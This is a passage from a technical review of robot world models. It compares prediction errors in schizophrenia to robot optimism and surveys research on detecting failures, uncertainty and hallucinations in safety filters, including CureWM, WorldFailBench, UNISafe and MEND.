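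Their alternative is active inference, a theory in which predictions cause movements rather than just accompany them. The brain predicts the sensations of a moving arm, and reflexes move the arm until the sensations match. At first, however, the senses indicate that the arm is still. If the brain gave this evidence its usual weight, it would abandon the prediction and the arm would never move. So the brain temporarily gives sensory evidence less weight, and any touch during that time feels weaker, whether or not it was predictable.

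On this account, the brain in schizophrenia fails to reduce the weight it gives to sensory evidence. Self-produced touch then feels as strong as any other touch, so patients match forces accurately. To move, the brain has to compensate by becoming overconfident in its predictions. When Brown and colleagues simulated this combination, the simulated person matched forces accurately but wrongly inferred that an outside force was working against them.

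Adams, Stephan and colleagues (2013), in *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis*, compare delusions to a driver's response to an oversensitive temperature warning light. The light keeps flashing, so the driver takes the car to a garage, which finds no fault. When the flashing continues, the driver begins to suspect the garage. This looks like paranoia to someone who has never seen the light, but it follows from trusting the light too much. Similarly, the brain could predict well and detect mismatches correctly, yet still reach a false belief by giving those mismatches too much weight.

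The objections do not rule out a forward model. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that delaying the touch or changing its direction relative to the movement affects the illusion, which a general loss of sensitivity during movement would not easily explain. There may be two effects, a broad reduction in sensitivity and a more specific one that depends on prediction. Active inference is also hard to test, because it can explain almost any pattern of errors by changing the weights. Measuring the weights separately, as Kirsch and colleagues tried to do, makes it easier to test.

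### Missed errors and false attributions

Patients who claim to move a paralysed arm miss a large error, much as an optimistic robot model predicts success for an action that fails. People with delusions of control attribute their own normal movements to someone else. Fasola and colleagues note that, in experiments with altered feedback, people with schizophrenia accept larger deviations as their own movements than healthy people do. This suggests that the two conditions are not simple opposites, because people who were just too quick to blame an outside cause should accept only smaller deviations.

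A noisy prediction could lead to both mistakes. Suppose the difference between the predicted and felt direction of a normal movement averages zero but varies between movements, and the brain treats a movement as someone else's if the difference is above a threshold. The table gives the results for normally distributed differences.

| Typical variation | Threshold | Own movements rejected | Movements altered by 15 degrees accepted |
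|---|---|---|---|
| 4 degrees | 10 degrees | 1% | 11% |
| 8 degrees | 10 degrees | 21% | 27% |
| 8 degrees | 20 degrees | 1% | 73% |

Doubling the variation makes the person reject about a fifth of their own movements. Raising the threshold fixes that, but the person then accepts most of the altered movements. Engineers face the same trade-off with a robot's collision detector.

This example does not establish that noise causes either condition, and both involve more than a comparison. A threshold can't explain why a patient who has just failed to open a jar expects to succeed next time, or why someone with a delusion believes that a particular person is moving their arm. Neglect, loss of sensation and the way people form beliefs can all affect what patients report, so we can't safely infer from either condition that a forward model has failed.

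Delusions of control also concern who caused a movement, while a robot's safety check mainly has to determine whether the result is safe. The closest robotic equivalent is a false alarm from a collision detector with a faulty friction model. Engineers can trace that error by moving the robot's arm where it can't touch anything, but researchers usually have to infer a patient's prediction, sensation and the difference between them from what the patient says and does.

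## Do robot world models foresee the robot's own failures?

A robot's world model can predict success for an action that is bound to fail, much as patients who claim to move a paralysed arm expect to succeed. Researchers call the model's error optimism. They test for it by giving a model actions that fail and checking whether it predicts the failure.

### Why a model might expect every grasp to succeed

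World models learn mostly from recordings of robots doing their tasks correctly. Failed attempts are scarce, and engineers often remove them. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, suggest that a model trained this way learns what usually happens in a scene and lets the action adjust that expectation only slightly:

p(future | scene, action) ∝ p(future | scene) · adjustment for the action

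Suppose a model is trained on many scenes of mugs on tables, and the robot picked up the mug in nearly all of them. From the scene alone, the model's odds of success are 19 to 1. The robot then proposes a lift with the gripper half open, which shifts the model's odds towards failure by a factor of 4. The odds are still 19 to 4 in favour of success, a probability of 83%.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models Dream of Success* that if every situation in the training recordings appears with only one action, a model that ignores actions can fit the outcomes as well as one that uses them, because the situation already determines the action. This holds even if some of the recordings show failures.

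The proof no longer applies if the same situation appears twice, once with an action that works and once with an action that fails. A model that ignores the action has to give both the same probability of success, p. The usual training penalty for the pair is

penalty = −log p − log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is about 1.39. A model that uses the action can bring it close to zero, so training now favours using the action.

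The proof shows that a model could ignore actions without penalty, but not that real models do. A network might learn from similar scenes how much actions matter. But at least one released model seems to have learned very little about their effects. Xu and colleagues took 40 recorded runs of a two-armed robot and changed the actions they gave to Cosmos-Policy, the world-action model introduced earlier. The changed actions would freeze the arms, reverse the order of the movements or open both grippers. The predicted chance of success changed by less than 0.01. The researchers did not carry out these actions, but a robot with frozen arms is unlikely to finish its task.

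### Altering actions so that they should fail

*MiraBench* tests for optimism on a larger scale. Yang and colleagues started with successful movements and altered them in six ways:

- weakening the grip by halving the commands to the hand
- opening the hand while it carries the object
- shifting the hand's timing so that it lets go too early
- shaking the arms during contact
- tilting the wrists by about 46 degrees
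- making the arm reach 30% too far

Some of the models took these altered commands directly. Others took written instructions, so the researchers described the failure in words, for example by saying that the robot lets go of an apple before reaching the crate.

The researchers define optimism as the share of failing actions for which a model predicts success. To measure it, they generated one video from the original action and one from the altered action. A vision-language model then compared seven pairs of frames from near the end of the two videos. The prediction counted as optimistic if the object was in about the same place in both frames of most pairs.

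Optimism ranged from 13% to 87% across 12 versions of several models, and it was above 50% in nine of them. After further training on successful demonstrations, the smaller version of DreamDojo completed 92% of ordinary tasks, up from 14%, but its optimism also rose, from 51% to 77%. The larger version's optimism was 87% both before and after this training.

The first of two weaknesses in these figures is that the comparison detects whether the altered action changed the prediction, not whether the prediction shows success. Before the extra training, the larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of ordinary tasks, so in many of its matching pairs, both videos presumably showed the same failure. Its 87% is better evidence that its predictions did not depend on the action than that it predicted success.

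The second is that Yang and colleagues assumed the altered actions would fail without carrying them out. When Xu and colleagues ran the same six types of alteration in another simulator, 1,196 of 1,680 altered movements still succeeded. Many of those alterations were mild, but more than half of the movements succeeded even at the strongest setting. A model that predicts success for an altered action, such as one with a tilted wrist, may therefore be right.

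### Testing predictions against real outcomes

Xu and colleagues avoided both problems by carrying out each altered movement and recording the result. Their main test used Cosmos-Policy on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated robot-arm tasks. Cosmos-Policy gives each predicted future a value, a score for how well the task is going. The researchers counted a prediction as optimistic if the action failed but the value was above 0.5, and as a false alarm if the action succeeded but the value was 0.5 or lower.

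They also report the AUROC, called AUC in earlier sections. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Unlike optimism, the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

The comparison model had extra training on Cosmos-Policy's official data. It gave success-like values to about 80% of 484 confirmed failures but only 69% of the successful movements, and its AUROC was 0.495. If a safety filter had used this model, 32% of the movements it approved would have failed, compared with 29% if it had approved every movement.

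The official data included 300 failed runs among 2,000 recordings, so a lack of failures cannot be the whole explanation. The data mostly lacked examples of different actions taken from the same starting point.

The researchers' remedy, CureWM, supplies them by taking a successful demonstration, leaving the first part unchanged and altering the rest by varying amounts. The researchers then run the new version in a simulator or on a real robot to see whether it works. Xu and colleagues added 242 failures and 580 successes made this way to the official data, and trained the same network with the same objective. All the altered movements came from LIBERO-Goal, so the other three task sets test whether the improvement carries over.

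| Task set | Optimism, before and after | AUROC, before and after | False alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80%, 30% | 0.495, 0.743 | 31%, 38% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64%, 48% | 0.522, 0.629 | 36%, 35% |
| LIBERO-Object | 54%, 37% | 0.466, 0.587 | 57%, 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5%, 2.5% | 0.483, 0.493 | 99%, 99% |

On LIBERO-Goal, 16% of the movements that a filter using the retrained model would have approved failed, half the earlier share. The 30% figure comes from the best of four training runs, and the average across all four was 38%. Most of the demonstrations used to create the test movements were also in the official data, but the model had not seen the altered versions.

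### Why low optimism can be misleading

On LIBERO-10, the original model's optimism of only 2.5% doesn't show that it could foresee failures, because it also predicted failure for 99% of the movements that succeeded. A model that always predicts failure would have an optimism of zero, but a robot that relied on it would never act. The AUROC was close to 0.5 both before and after the extra training, which means the model barely distinguished movements that would fail from those that would succeed.

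The way Cosmos-Policy learns its values may be partly responsible. Success counts for less the further away it is, shrinking by 1% per step. Even a certain success would therefore have a value below 0.5 if it were more than 68 steps away:

0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.4998

LIBERO-10 consists of long tasks, so a low value may often mean "not finished yet" rather than "about to fail".

Another experiment shows how training can produce this kind of false improvement. Xu and colleagues labelled all the altered movements as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. The model trained on these labels had an optimism of 10% on the failures used in training, lower than CureWM's 17%. But it gave successful actions an average value of only 0.147, and its optimism on new failures was 58%, nearly twice CureWM's.

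### How far the repair reaches

CureWM's gains varied by type of failure. The AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips and from 0.57 to 0.78 for early releases, but stayed at about 0.5 for shaking during contact. For tilted wrists, it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but the false alarm rate nearly doubled, from 35% to 68%. Tilted wrists accounted for about 70% of the overall increase in false alarms.

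The researchers also left out one type of alteration at a time to see whether the model could learn about it from the others. This worked fairly well for weak grips and early releases. For tilted wrists, optimism fell from 83% to 75% on one group of failures but rose from 58% to 70% on another. So a repaired model may still miss kinds of failure that engineers did not think to include.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a robot's natural failures would work as well as failures from altered movements, using 140 of each. After training on the natural failures, the model's values for successful actions were on average only 0.014 higher than for failing ones, compared with 0.124 after training on the altered movements. This fits the proof, because each altered movement begins exactly like a successful one, while the natural failures differed from successful runs from the first step. But the test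 failures were all altered movements too, which gave that kind of training an advantage.

The researchers then tried the method on a real arm that picks up a cup and puts it down elsewhere. They used Ctrl-World, which predicts video but not a value, so they checked whether the predicted ending was closer to a recorded success or a recorded failure. When the model was trained only on successful runs, its predictions looked like successes for 27 of 30 failing movements. With CureWM, this happened for 10 of the 30.

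The distance measure probably overstates how often the models wrongly predict success. Three people watched the predicted videos for 15 of these failing movements without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, they judged that the task succeeded in 8 of the videos from a model trained only on successes and in none of those from CureWM. By the distance measure, the counts were 13 and 6. CureWM clearly makes this error less often, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

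The real-arm test was also easier because every type of alteration except wrist tilts failed every time. The model could therefore do well by recognizing the type, without predicting what would happen to the cup. In simulation, the researchers could rule this out by comparing movements with the same type and strength of alteration, and the average AUROC still rose from 0.54 to 0.71. Training on the cup did not help the model predict failures with small cubes, although training on cubes did.

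### When better predictions make the robot worse

Cosmos-Policy uses one network to predict the future and to choose the robot's actions, so training on failures can affect both. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the released version opened a drawer in 28 of 30 attempts and closed a pair of doors in all 30. After brief training on altered grasps, it opened the drawer in 17 and closed the doors in 23.

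Adding altered drawer and door movements gave the best failure detection, raising the AUROC from 0.634 to 0.839. The robot then succeeded in 25 and 26 attempts, still fewer than before.

One cause seems to be that the network learned to imitate the failed actions. When Xu and colleagues trained it on altered grasps but stopped it from learning to reproduce the failed ones, success rose to 20 and 30. A separate world model would avoid this conflict, since it could learn from failures without training the policy to imitate them. The conflict hardly appeared on the LIBERO tasks, where average success was 96.8% for the comparison model and 96.6% for CureWM.

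### Letting a policy act inside the model

These tests gave the model a fixed series of actions. In *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a policy instead controls an imagined robot. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next image, and the policy responds to that image. *WorldFailBench* compares how policies fail in the world model with how the same policies fail from the same starting points in a conventional simulator or on a real robot.

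The largest test used seven world models and five policies on 20 tasks from RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots. The researchers also ran the policies in RoboTwin a second time to measure how much the results vary by chance.

The researchers first divided failures by cause. In a planning failure, the robot chooses the wrong object or does things in the wrong order. In an execution failure, it attempts the right action but, for example, drops the object. The world models' predictions of how often these failures occurred were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. The two sets of RoboTwin runs differed by only 6 points.

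The models were worse at predicting the stage at which a policy fails. When arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of RoboTwin runs and while placing a block in 16%. DreamDojo predicted 6% and 46%. A safety monitor that relied on DreamDojo would have focused on placing, although grasping failures were more common.

In the third test, Zhang and colleagues looked for sharp boundaries between success and failure. They moved, turned or resized an object in small steps and selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 points. They then measured the real change again with new runs, so that a lucky first result would not distort the comparison.

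In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model understated the change in a policy's success rate. For example, turning a bottle a further 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but two models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement. The comparisons are not independent, because all seven models were tested on the same 60 pairs. When the real change is 100 points, a model can only match or understate it, but the errors were too large for this limit to explain. Depending on the model and the type of change, the predicted changes were off by an average of 46 to 72 points, compared with 2 points or less between repeated RoboTwin measurements.

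A world model can understate the effect of a change and still be too pessimistic about the robot's success. On LIBERO, turning a book by a further 10 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% at both angles. In another LIBERO task, DreamDojo predicted that the robot would fail to grasp a can of soup in at least 98% of runs, but it actually failed in between 18% and 36%.

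All of these models had received extra training on expert demonstrations, so such training does not always make predictions optimistic. This may be partly because the policy responds to generated images. A small flaw in an image could lead the policy to choose a bad action, which the model then correctly shows failing.

### How success rates can still agree

Zhang and colleagues note that other studies have found encouraging agreement between policies' success rates in world models and on real robots. Their own results partly support this. Policies' success rates in one model, DW05, had a correlation of 0.60 with their success rates in RoboTwin, but the correlation for the stages at which the policies failed was only 0.05.

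Both results can be true because a success rate is an average. Suppose a model predicted 50% success for the bottle at both angles. The real rates were 100% and 0%, so the model's average would be right, but a robot could not use the predictions to decide which of the two attempts to refuse. The success rates would also match if a robot dropped a cloth in 30% of real runs and reached for the wrong object in 30% of imagined ones, even though the failures are different.

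Engineers may need only averages to choose the better of two policies, but a safety filter has to be accurate for each action it checks.

### A model that usually predicted failure correctly

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a method that lets a policy practise inside a world model. In one task, a real robot had to fit a square block with a hole over a peg, with 5 millimetres of clearance. The world model correctly predicted that a misaligned block would not go on, but in another run it missed the moment when the block jammed. The researchers describe such misses as "relatively rare" on their validation set but give no figure.

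The policies' improvement is indirect evidence that the model's predictions depended on the robot's actions. WMPO learns by comparing successful and failed imagined attempts from the same start. If the model had predicted success whatever the robot did, the policy would have had nothing to learn from. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 34% to 47% with 128 recorded runs, and to 58% with 1,280. On the real robot it rose from 53% to 70%, though with 30 trials that difference could be chance.

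Several differences could explain why this model did better than those in the other tests. Zhu and colleagues had trained it further on runs by the same policy, including failures, and they report that it predicted failure unreliably without this step. For the real task they collected 128 runs, of which about 60 were probably failures. When Xu and colleagues trained on natural failures, they had an average of only 14 per task.

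The tests also differed in what the models had to predict. WMPO's model predicted the behaviour of a policy it had already seen at work, while CureWM's predicted the results of deliberately altered actions that the policy might never propose. WMPO's test is closer to real use for a filter that checks one familiar policy on one task. CureWM's test becomes more relevant if the robot searches through many possible actions, because it is then more likely to reach unfamiliar ones.

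Both studies suggest that engineers should not trust a released model to predict failures until they have trained and tested it on failures in the relevant task. The latent safety filter that prevented spilled sweets is consistent with this, since its world model had learned from 150 recorded spills. Spills are easy to record, but nobody can let a robot injure people or cut the wrong tissue to obtain training data. Simulation can supply some of the missing cases, and *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) uses simulated failures to train robot world models. If a failure is in neither the recordings nor the simulator, the robot would need some other sign that its prediction is unreliable.

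## Can a world model tell when its prediction is unreliable?

A world model's prediction can go wrong and still look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, by Junwon Seo, Kensuke Nakamura and Andrea Bajcsy, gives an example. A simulated car moving at a constant speed has to steer around a circle and a rectangle, but the recordings used to train its world model never show it inside the rectangle. When the researchers gave the model steering commands that led into the rectangle, it predicted that the car would enter and then jump to a safe part of the map.

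A latent safety filter could approve those commands, because its safety value depends on the state the model predicts. Checking whether that state looks unusual would not help, since the car's new position appears many times in the training data. The jump to that position is unusual, so a useful check has to consider the state before the action, the action itself, and the predicted state.

### Counting uncertainty as a failure

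The researchers' remedy, UNISafe, adds several small networks to the filter. Each one takes the current latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. The networks learn from the same recorded transitions but start from different random settings. They should make similar predictions where recordings are plentiful and differ where there are none, because no training data constrains their predictions there. UNISafe uses this disagreement as its measure of epistemic uncertainty.

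Some outcomes vary by chance even in familiar situations, such as exactly how a falling block lands. Each network therefore predicts a range of outcomes, described by an average and a typical variation, σ. UNISafe takes the uncertainty of all the predictions pooled together and subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. What remains is the disagreement. For two networks that predict a single quantity with the same σ, and whose averages are a distance d apart, the formula reduces to

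disagreement = log( 2 / (1 + exp(−d² / 4σ²)) )

Suppose the two networks predict positions 4 centimetres apart. If σ is 5 centimetres, the two ranges overlap almost completely and the disagreement is 0.08. If σ is 1 centimetre, they barely overlap and the disagreement is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. The same principle applies to a real latent state, which contains hundreds of numbers or more, and to the five or ten networks that UNISafe uses.

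To make the robot avoid uncertain transitions, UNISafe replaces the classifier score l(z) in the safety value with

min{ l(z), κ · (ε − u) }

Here u is the disagreement about the transition that led to z, ε is the highest acceptable disagreement, and κ is a positive constant. Suppose ε is 0.5, κ is 1, and the car's position after the jump has a classifier score of 0.8. If the disagreement about the jump is 0.9, the combined score is −0.4, so the jump counts as a failure no matter how safe the destination looks. The filter also turns the car away before it reaches a point where every option leads to unfamiliar situations.

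The backup policy learns from the same combined score, so it favours familiar actions. If even the backup action causes too much disagreement, the robot stops and asks for help.

### Tests with a car and towers of blocks

Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe on a car, using training data that contained no failures. They recorded 1,000 runs that stayed out of two danger zones at opposite edges of the map. Because they knew exactly how the car moves, they could calculate which states were truly unsafe. They then built safety values from several warning signals and set every threshold with the same held-out runs.

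| Warning signal | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states recognized |
|---|---|---|
| How unfamiliar the state is | 99% | 56% |
| How unfamiliar the state and action are together | 98% | 87% |
| Spread of the networks' average predictions | 88% | 97% |
| UNISafe's disagreement measure | 93% | 95% |

The signal that ignored the action missed 44% of the unsafe states. The plain spread did almost as well as UNISafe's measure, probably because this task has little randomness.

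In another version, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data combined 1,000 careful runs with 50 random ones, a few of which hit the obstacle. The original latent safety filter classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. With 500 random runs, the two filters were equally accurate, so using uncertainty helped most when the training data contained few failures.

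This version also shows that an action can be safe even when the model is uncertain about it. Driving off the map was safe, but the training data did not cover it, so UNISafe would have penalized a successful escape. The researchers avoided this by using the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty off the map, but a real robot would not have that information.

In the next test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The researchers tested two policies, one that had learned by trial and error and one that had learned by imitating successful runs. A harder version of the task varied the blocks' size, weight and friction.

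| Policy and task | Failures, no filter | Failures, original filter | Failures, UNISafe | Unfinished, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error, standard | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation, standard | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Trial and error, harder | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Imitation, harder | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

Of the methods in the table, UNISafe had the fewest failures in every row. This was partly because it left more attempts unfinished, but safe completions also rose, from 58% without a filter to 72% in the first row and from 17% to 38% in the last. Using the plain spread instead gave slightly fewer failures in the first row (18%) but left 28% of attempts unfinished.

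The researchers then had a real robot arm play Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a wooden tower without knocking it down. The tower collapsed in 90 of the 720 training recordings. To test the filters, the researchers replayed the commands from 50 attempts that had toppled the tower and let each filter intervene. The tower fell in 41 of the 50 replays with the original filter and in 4 with UNISafe.

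That difference is far too large to be chance. But every replay was heading for a collapse, so the test does not measure how often UNISafe interrupts harmless moves. The blocks were also arranged almost the same way each time. The researchers say the model could not reliably protect a completely different tower, though UNISafe could recognize it as unfamiliar and stop.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

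UNISafe sets its threshold by conformal calibration, which doesn't guarantee safety. For Jenga, the researchers set aside 30 runs of the same kind as the training data. For each run, they found the level of disagreement that only a tenth of its steps exceeded. They used the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as the threshold.

This guarantees that a new run of the same kind has at least a 90% chance of keeping at least 90% of its steps below the threshold. That guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets of 30 runs, so the chance for any particular threshold may be lower. By the standard formula, about 4% of calibration sets this small would give a threshold for which that chance is below 80%.

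The guarantee covers only familiar runs so, as with the surgical monitor, it sets no minimum for how many dangers the filter detects. The invented counts below show why. Each signal's threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 familiar transitions, and the robot then encounters 100 dangerous transitions unlike any in its training data.

| Signal (invented counts) | Familiar transitions accepted | Unfamiliar dangers detected |
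|---|---|---|
| Usually rises in unfamiliar situations | 950 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| A random number | 950 of 1,000 | 5 of 100 |
| Usually falls in unfamiliar situations | 950 of 1,000 | 1 of 100 |

All three signals, including the random number, meet the same calibration target. In the car experiment, Seo and colleagues calibrated all the signals on the same runs, but the share of unsafe states detected using the resulting safety values ranged from 56% to 97%. Engineers can measure the detection rate only by testing on unfamiliar dangers, and such a test covers only the dangers they thought to include.

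Seo and colleagues argue that any transition above the threshold is reliably unfamiliar, because familiar ones rarely exceed it. But if unfamiliar transitions are rare, most alarms could still be false, as in the earlier ReAP example.

### Three kinds of hallucination

UNISafe needs extra networks to measure uncertainty. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) looked for warning signals that a world model can produce without extra networks. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for later tests.

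The model encodes each image as a latent state, predicts the next latent state by gradually refining random noise, and decodes the result into an image. Hansen and Wang describe three kinds of hallucination and three signals for detecting them, with each signal roughly matched to one kind.

| Kind of hallucination | Example | Warning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | The encoder and decoder show a new maze with the walls of a familiar one | How much a predicted latent state changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again |
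| Action-marginalized | The predicted future is nearly the same whatever the action | How much the prediction keeps shifting late in the refinement |
| Scene-diverging | After a point in the game Pong, the ball jumps back into play | How much predictions from different random noise vary |

The researchers divided each signal by the amount of movement in the scene, because fast movement raised all three signals. They compared the signals with the model's accuracy on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. They measured accuracy by how much closer the predicted images were to the real ones than copies of the last real image were. Each signal had a correlation of about −0.80 with accuracy, so higher signals went with worse predictions. The sequences came from familiar tasks, so the result does not show how well the signals work on new tasks.

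Part of the correlation may come from how much the scene moves. In a nearly still scene, copying the last image is hard to beat, so the model scores badly even if its error is small. The signals are also larger in still scenes because they are divided by the amount of movement. The three signals identified tasks on which the model did no better than copying with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, but the amount of movement alone reached 0.93. The signals had a clearer advantage in identifying tasks on which the model ignored actions, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.80 for movement.

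### Is hallucination mainly a matter of missing data?

Hansen and Wang conclude that models hallucinate mainly where their training data includes too few similar states and actions. Their simplest measure of this coverage, the number of training images for a task, does not support the conclusion. It was a poor predictor of whether the model ignored actions (AUROC 0.60) or did no better than copying (0.53). But the measure is crude, since a thousand images can cover a swinging pendulum well and an arcade game badly. The distance to similar training examples was a better predictor (0.81 and 0.73), though still worse than the three signals.

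Changing the training data gives stronger evidence. The 20 tasks with the most images supplied 26% of the training data, and the 20 with the fewest supplied 0.7%. The researchers gave the dynamics model extra training in which every task appeared equally often. To check whether the model was using the actions, they swapped each action for one from another sequence and measured the ratio of the new error to the original error. Extra training with the balanced mix raised this ratio by 0.29, compared with 0.02 for extra training with the original mix.

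Tests of image encoders also suggest that missing data is the main cause of perceptual hallucinations. The researchers' own encoder and decoder reproduced images from familiar tasks well (38.3 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity) but did badly on new tasks (17.3 decibels). A ready-made encoder trained on far more video scored about 36.5 decibels on both.

For the other two kinds, the evidence shows that data matters, but not that it matters most. Hansen and Wang did not compare different designs of dynamics model, and they tested only one size, in simulation. Almost any error can also be blamed on poor coverage if coverage is defined broadly enough. The Cosmos-Policy data described earlier contained 300 failures but few examples of different actions from the same starting point. Whether that counts as poor coverage depends on what the data is supposed to cover.

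### Collecting the missing data

If missing data causes an error, a robot can use the warning signal to choose what to record next. Hansen and Wang's model simulates many action sequences and predicts how much it will hallucinate during each. The simulated robot then carries out the sequence with the highest predicted hallucination, and the model trains on the result. The researchers collected 50 runs this way for each of the ten new tasks and compared them with the same number of runs from other sources.

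| Source of the 50 runs per task | Gain over copying the last image (decibels) | Task score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No new data | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| Robot does nothing | +0.7 | 0.16 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.23 |
| Actions chosen by the warning signal | +3.0 | 0.33 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.36 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.36 |
| All sources combined | +4.0 | 0.39 |

Most of the improvement in prediction came from having any data on the new tasks. Even runs where the robot did nothing raised the gain by about 13 decibels. Targeted data seems to have helped the robot more than data from random actions, although each score comes from only three attempts per task. People who played freely, without knowing where the model was weak, produced better training data than was collected using the warning signal.

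UNISafe uses uncertainty to keep a robot away from unfamiliar transitions, while targeted data collection uses it to find them. In a simulator, the worst result is a failed run, but a real robot that tried the actions it could predict least well might break something or hurt someone. Engineers would have to restrict the search to actions that are safe for other reasons, which could exclude the failures the model most needs to learn.

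### Finding and correcting the wrong part of a prediction

Collecting more data takes time, so Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (*MEND*, 2026) tried to correct predictions without retraining the world model. MEND trains a separate network on real transitions. They add random noise to the true next latent state and train the network to estimate, given the current state, what change would remove the noise.

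MEND estimates the change needed to turn the world model's prediction into a plausible next state. A large change suggests a hallucination. Because each part of the latent state corresponds to a patch of the image, the size of the change in each patch shows where the error probably is. Applying a small part of the change corrects the prediction.

In tests of MEND on two simulated navigation tasks, a prediction counted as wrong if its error was above the median. MEND distinguished wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.80 in a room divided by a wall and 0.69 in a maze. A simpler measure, which scores how unusual a state is, reached 0.65 and 0.63. MEND was better at finding the wrong patches in the maze (0.87 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50) than in the room (0.71).

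The corrections improved at least 98% of single-step predictions, but reduced the average error by only 6.4% in the room and 3.0% in the maze. In longer predictions, MEND had to correct every step, and the benefit in the room shrank from 8.2% at the first step to 3.5% at the ninth. The researchers have not tested whether these corrections help a robot act better.

MEND's main limitation for safety is that it checks whether a predicted state is possible, not whether the proposed action would cause it. It could detect a prediction that a car jumps across the map, because no action has that effect. But if the model predicts that the car turns left when it would turn right, both positions are possible and MEND cannot identify the correct one. Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot recover from this kind of error. Giving the network the action as an input did not improve detection.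 A safety filter needs to identify which possible state an action would cause, since a lift that spills the sweets and one that keeps them in the bag both end in possible states.

### When all the predictors agree

UNISafe depends on its networks disagreeing when they are wrong. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested this with three networks that share an image encoder and predict how a T-shaped block moves when a disc pushes it. They calibrated an alarm to go off in 5% of ordinary runs, then changed the simulated world partway through other runs.

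When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its usual size, but the disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level, and the alarm went off in only 2% of runs. A change in lighting, which had no effect on how the block moved, raised the disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did. A signal like the third one in the table of invented counts can therefore occur in practice.

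The networks failed to detect the slippery floor because they barely used the block's motion. Each network received the three most recent images. When the researchers replaced the two older images with copies of the newest, which removed any sign of motion, predictions on the slippery floor were about as accurate as before. In the training data, the block moved only when the disc pushed it and friction never changed, so the networks could predict well without tracking the block's motion. Adding more networks would not help if they all failed to use that motion.

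Training on floors with different amounts of friction would probably fix this case. But engineers could not have learned from the disagreement that they needed this data, which is also a problem for targeted collection. The experiment also covered only one task, and its networks were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the released model they were based on. However, the released model also ignored the block's motion.

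A longer prediction can hide an error in another way. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested the type of world model that UNISafe uses on four simulated movement tasks. When the model started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high but soon fell to normal, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. The prediction had drifted back towards states common in the training data, much as the car jumped back to a safe place. UNISafe can still reject such a prediction if it detects the first bad step, because its safety value keeps the lowest score. If it misses that step, the later ones may look normal.

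Even when disagreement rises at the right moments, it may badly understate the error. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined a released world model of a four-legged robot, in which five predictors share most of one network. Over 100 steps, disagreement between the predictors ranked the errors well (a correlation of 0.90) but greatly understated their size. Only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected if the sizes had been correct. One cause was that the software gave all five predictors their average prediction at each step, which kept them from drifting apart. Letting each one continue from its own prediction raised the figure from 4.6% to 33%. Engineers could use this disagreement to compare two actions, but a safety margin based on its size would be far too small.

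### Confident errors in familiar situations

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still mispredict a familiar transition. The faulty model described earlier learned from sealed bags that a yanked bag keeps its sweets, and networks trained on the same recordings would probably make the same prediction. A full bag is a possible state, so MEND would have little to correct, and a clear picture of one would probably be unchanged after decoding and encoding. None of these signals would be likely to stop the robot from yanking an open bag.

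Adding spills to the recordings might not be enough. Suppose sealed and open bags look the same to the camera, and one recorded yank in five ends in a spill. Every network could correctly learn that a yank spills the sweets 20% of the time. UNISafe would treat this as chance variation and subtract it, leaving almost no disagreement. The safety value would average the two outcomes:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

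The value of "yanked" would then be min{0.4, 0.6} = 0.4, which is still above the 0.3 threshold, so the filter would approve a yank with a one-in-five chance of a spill. Seo and colleagues note that their method considers the expected outcome rather than the worst one. A more cautious rule could reject yanks, but it would also reject the harmless ones, because the latent state doesn't show whether the bag is open.

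## Does the model's internal state contain the hazard?

If open and sealed bags look the same to a robot's camera, the robot can't foresee which bag will spill its sweets when lifted. A better prediction model won't help, because the latent state doesn't include whether the bag is open. Similarly, if the latent state doesn't record temperature, the robot can't foresee that a pan is about to overheat, however far ahead it predicts.

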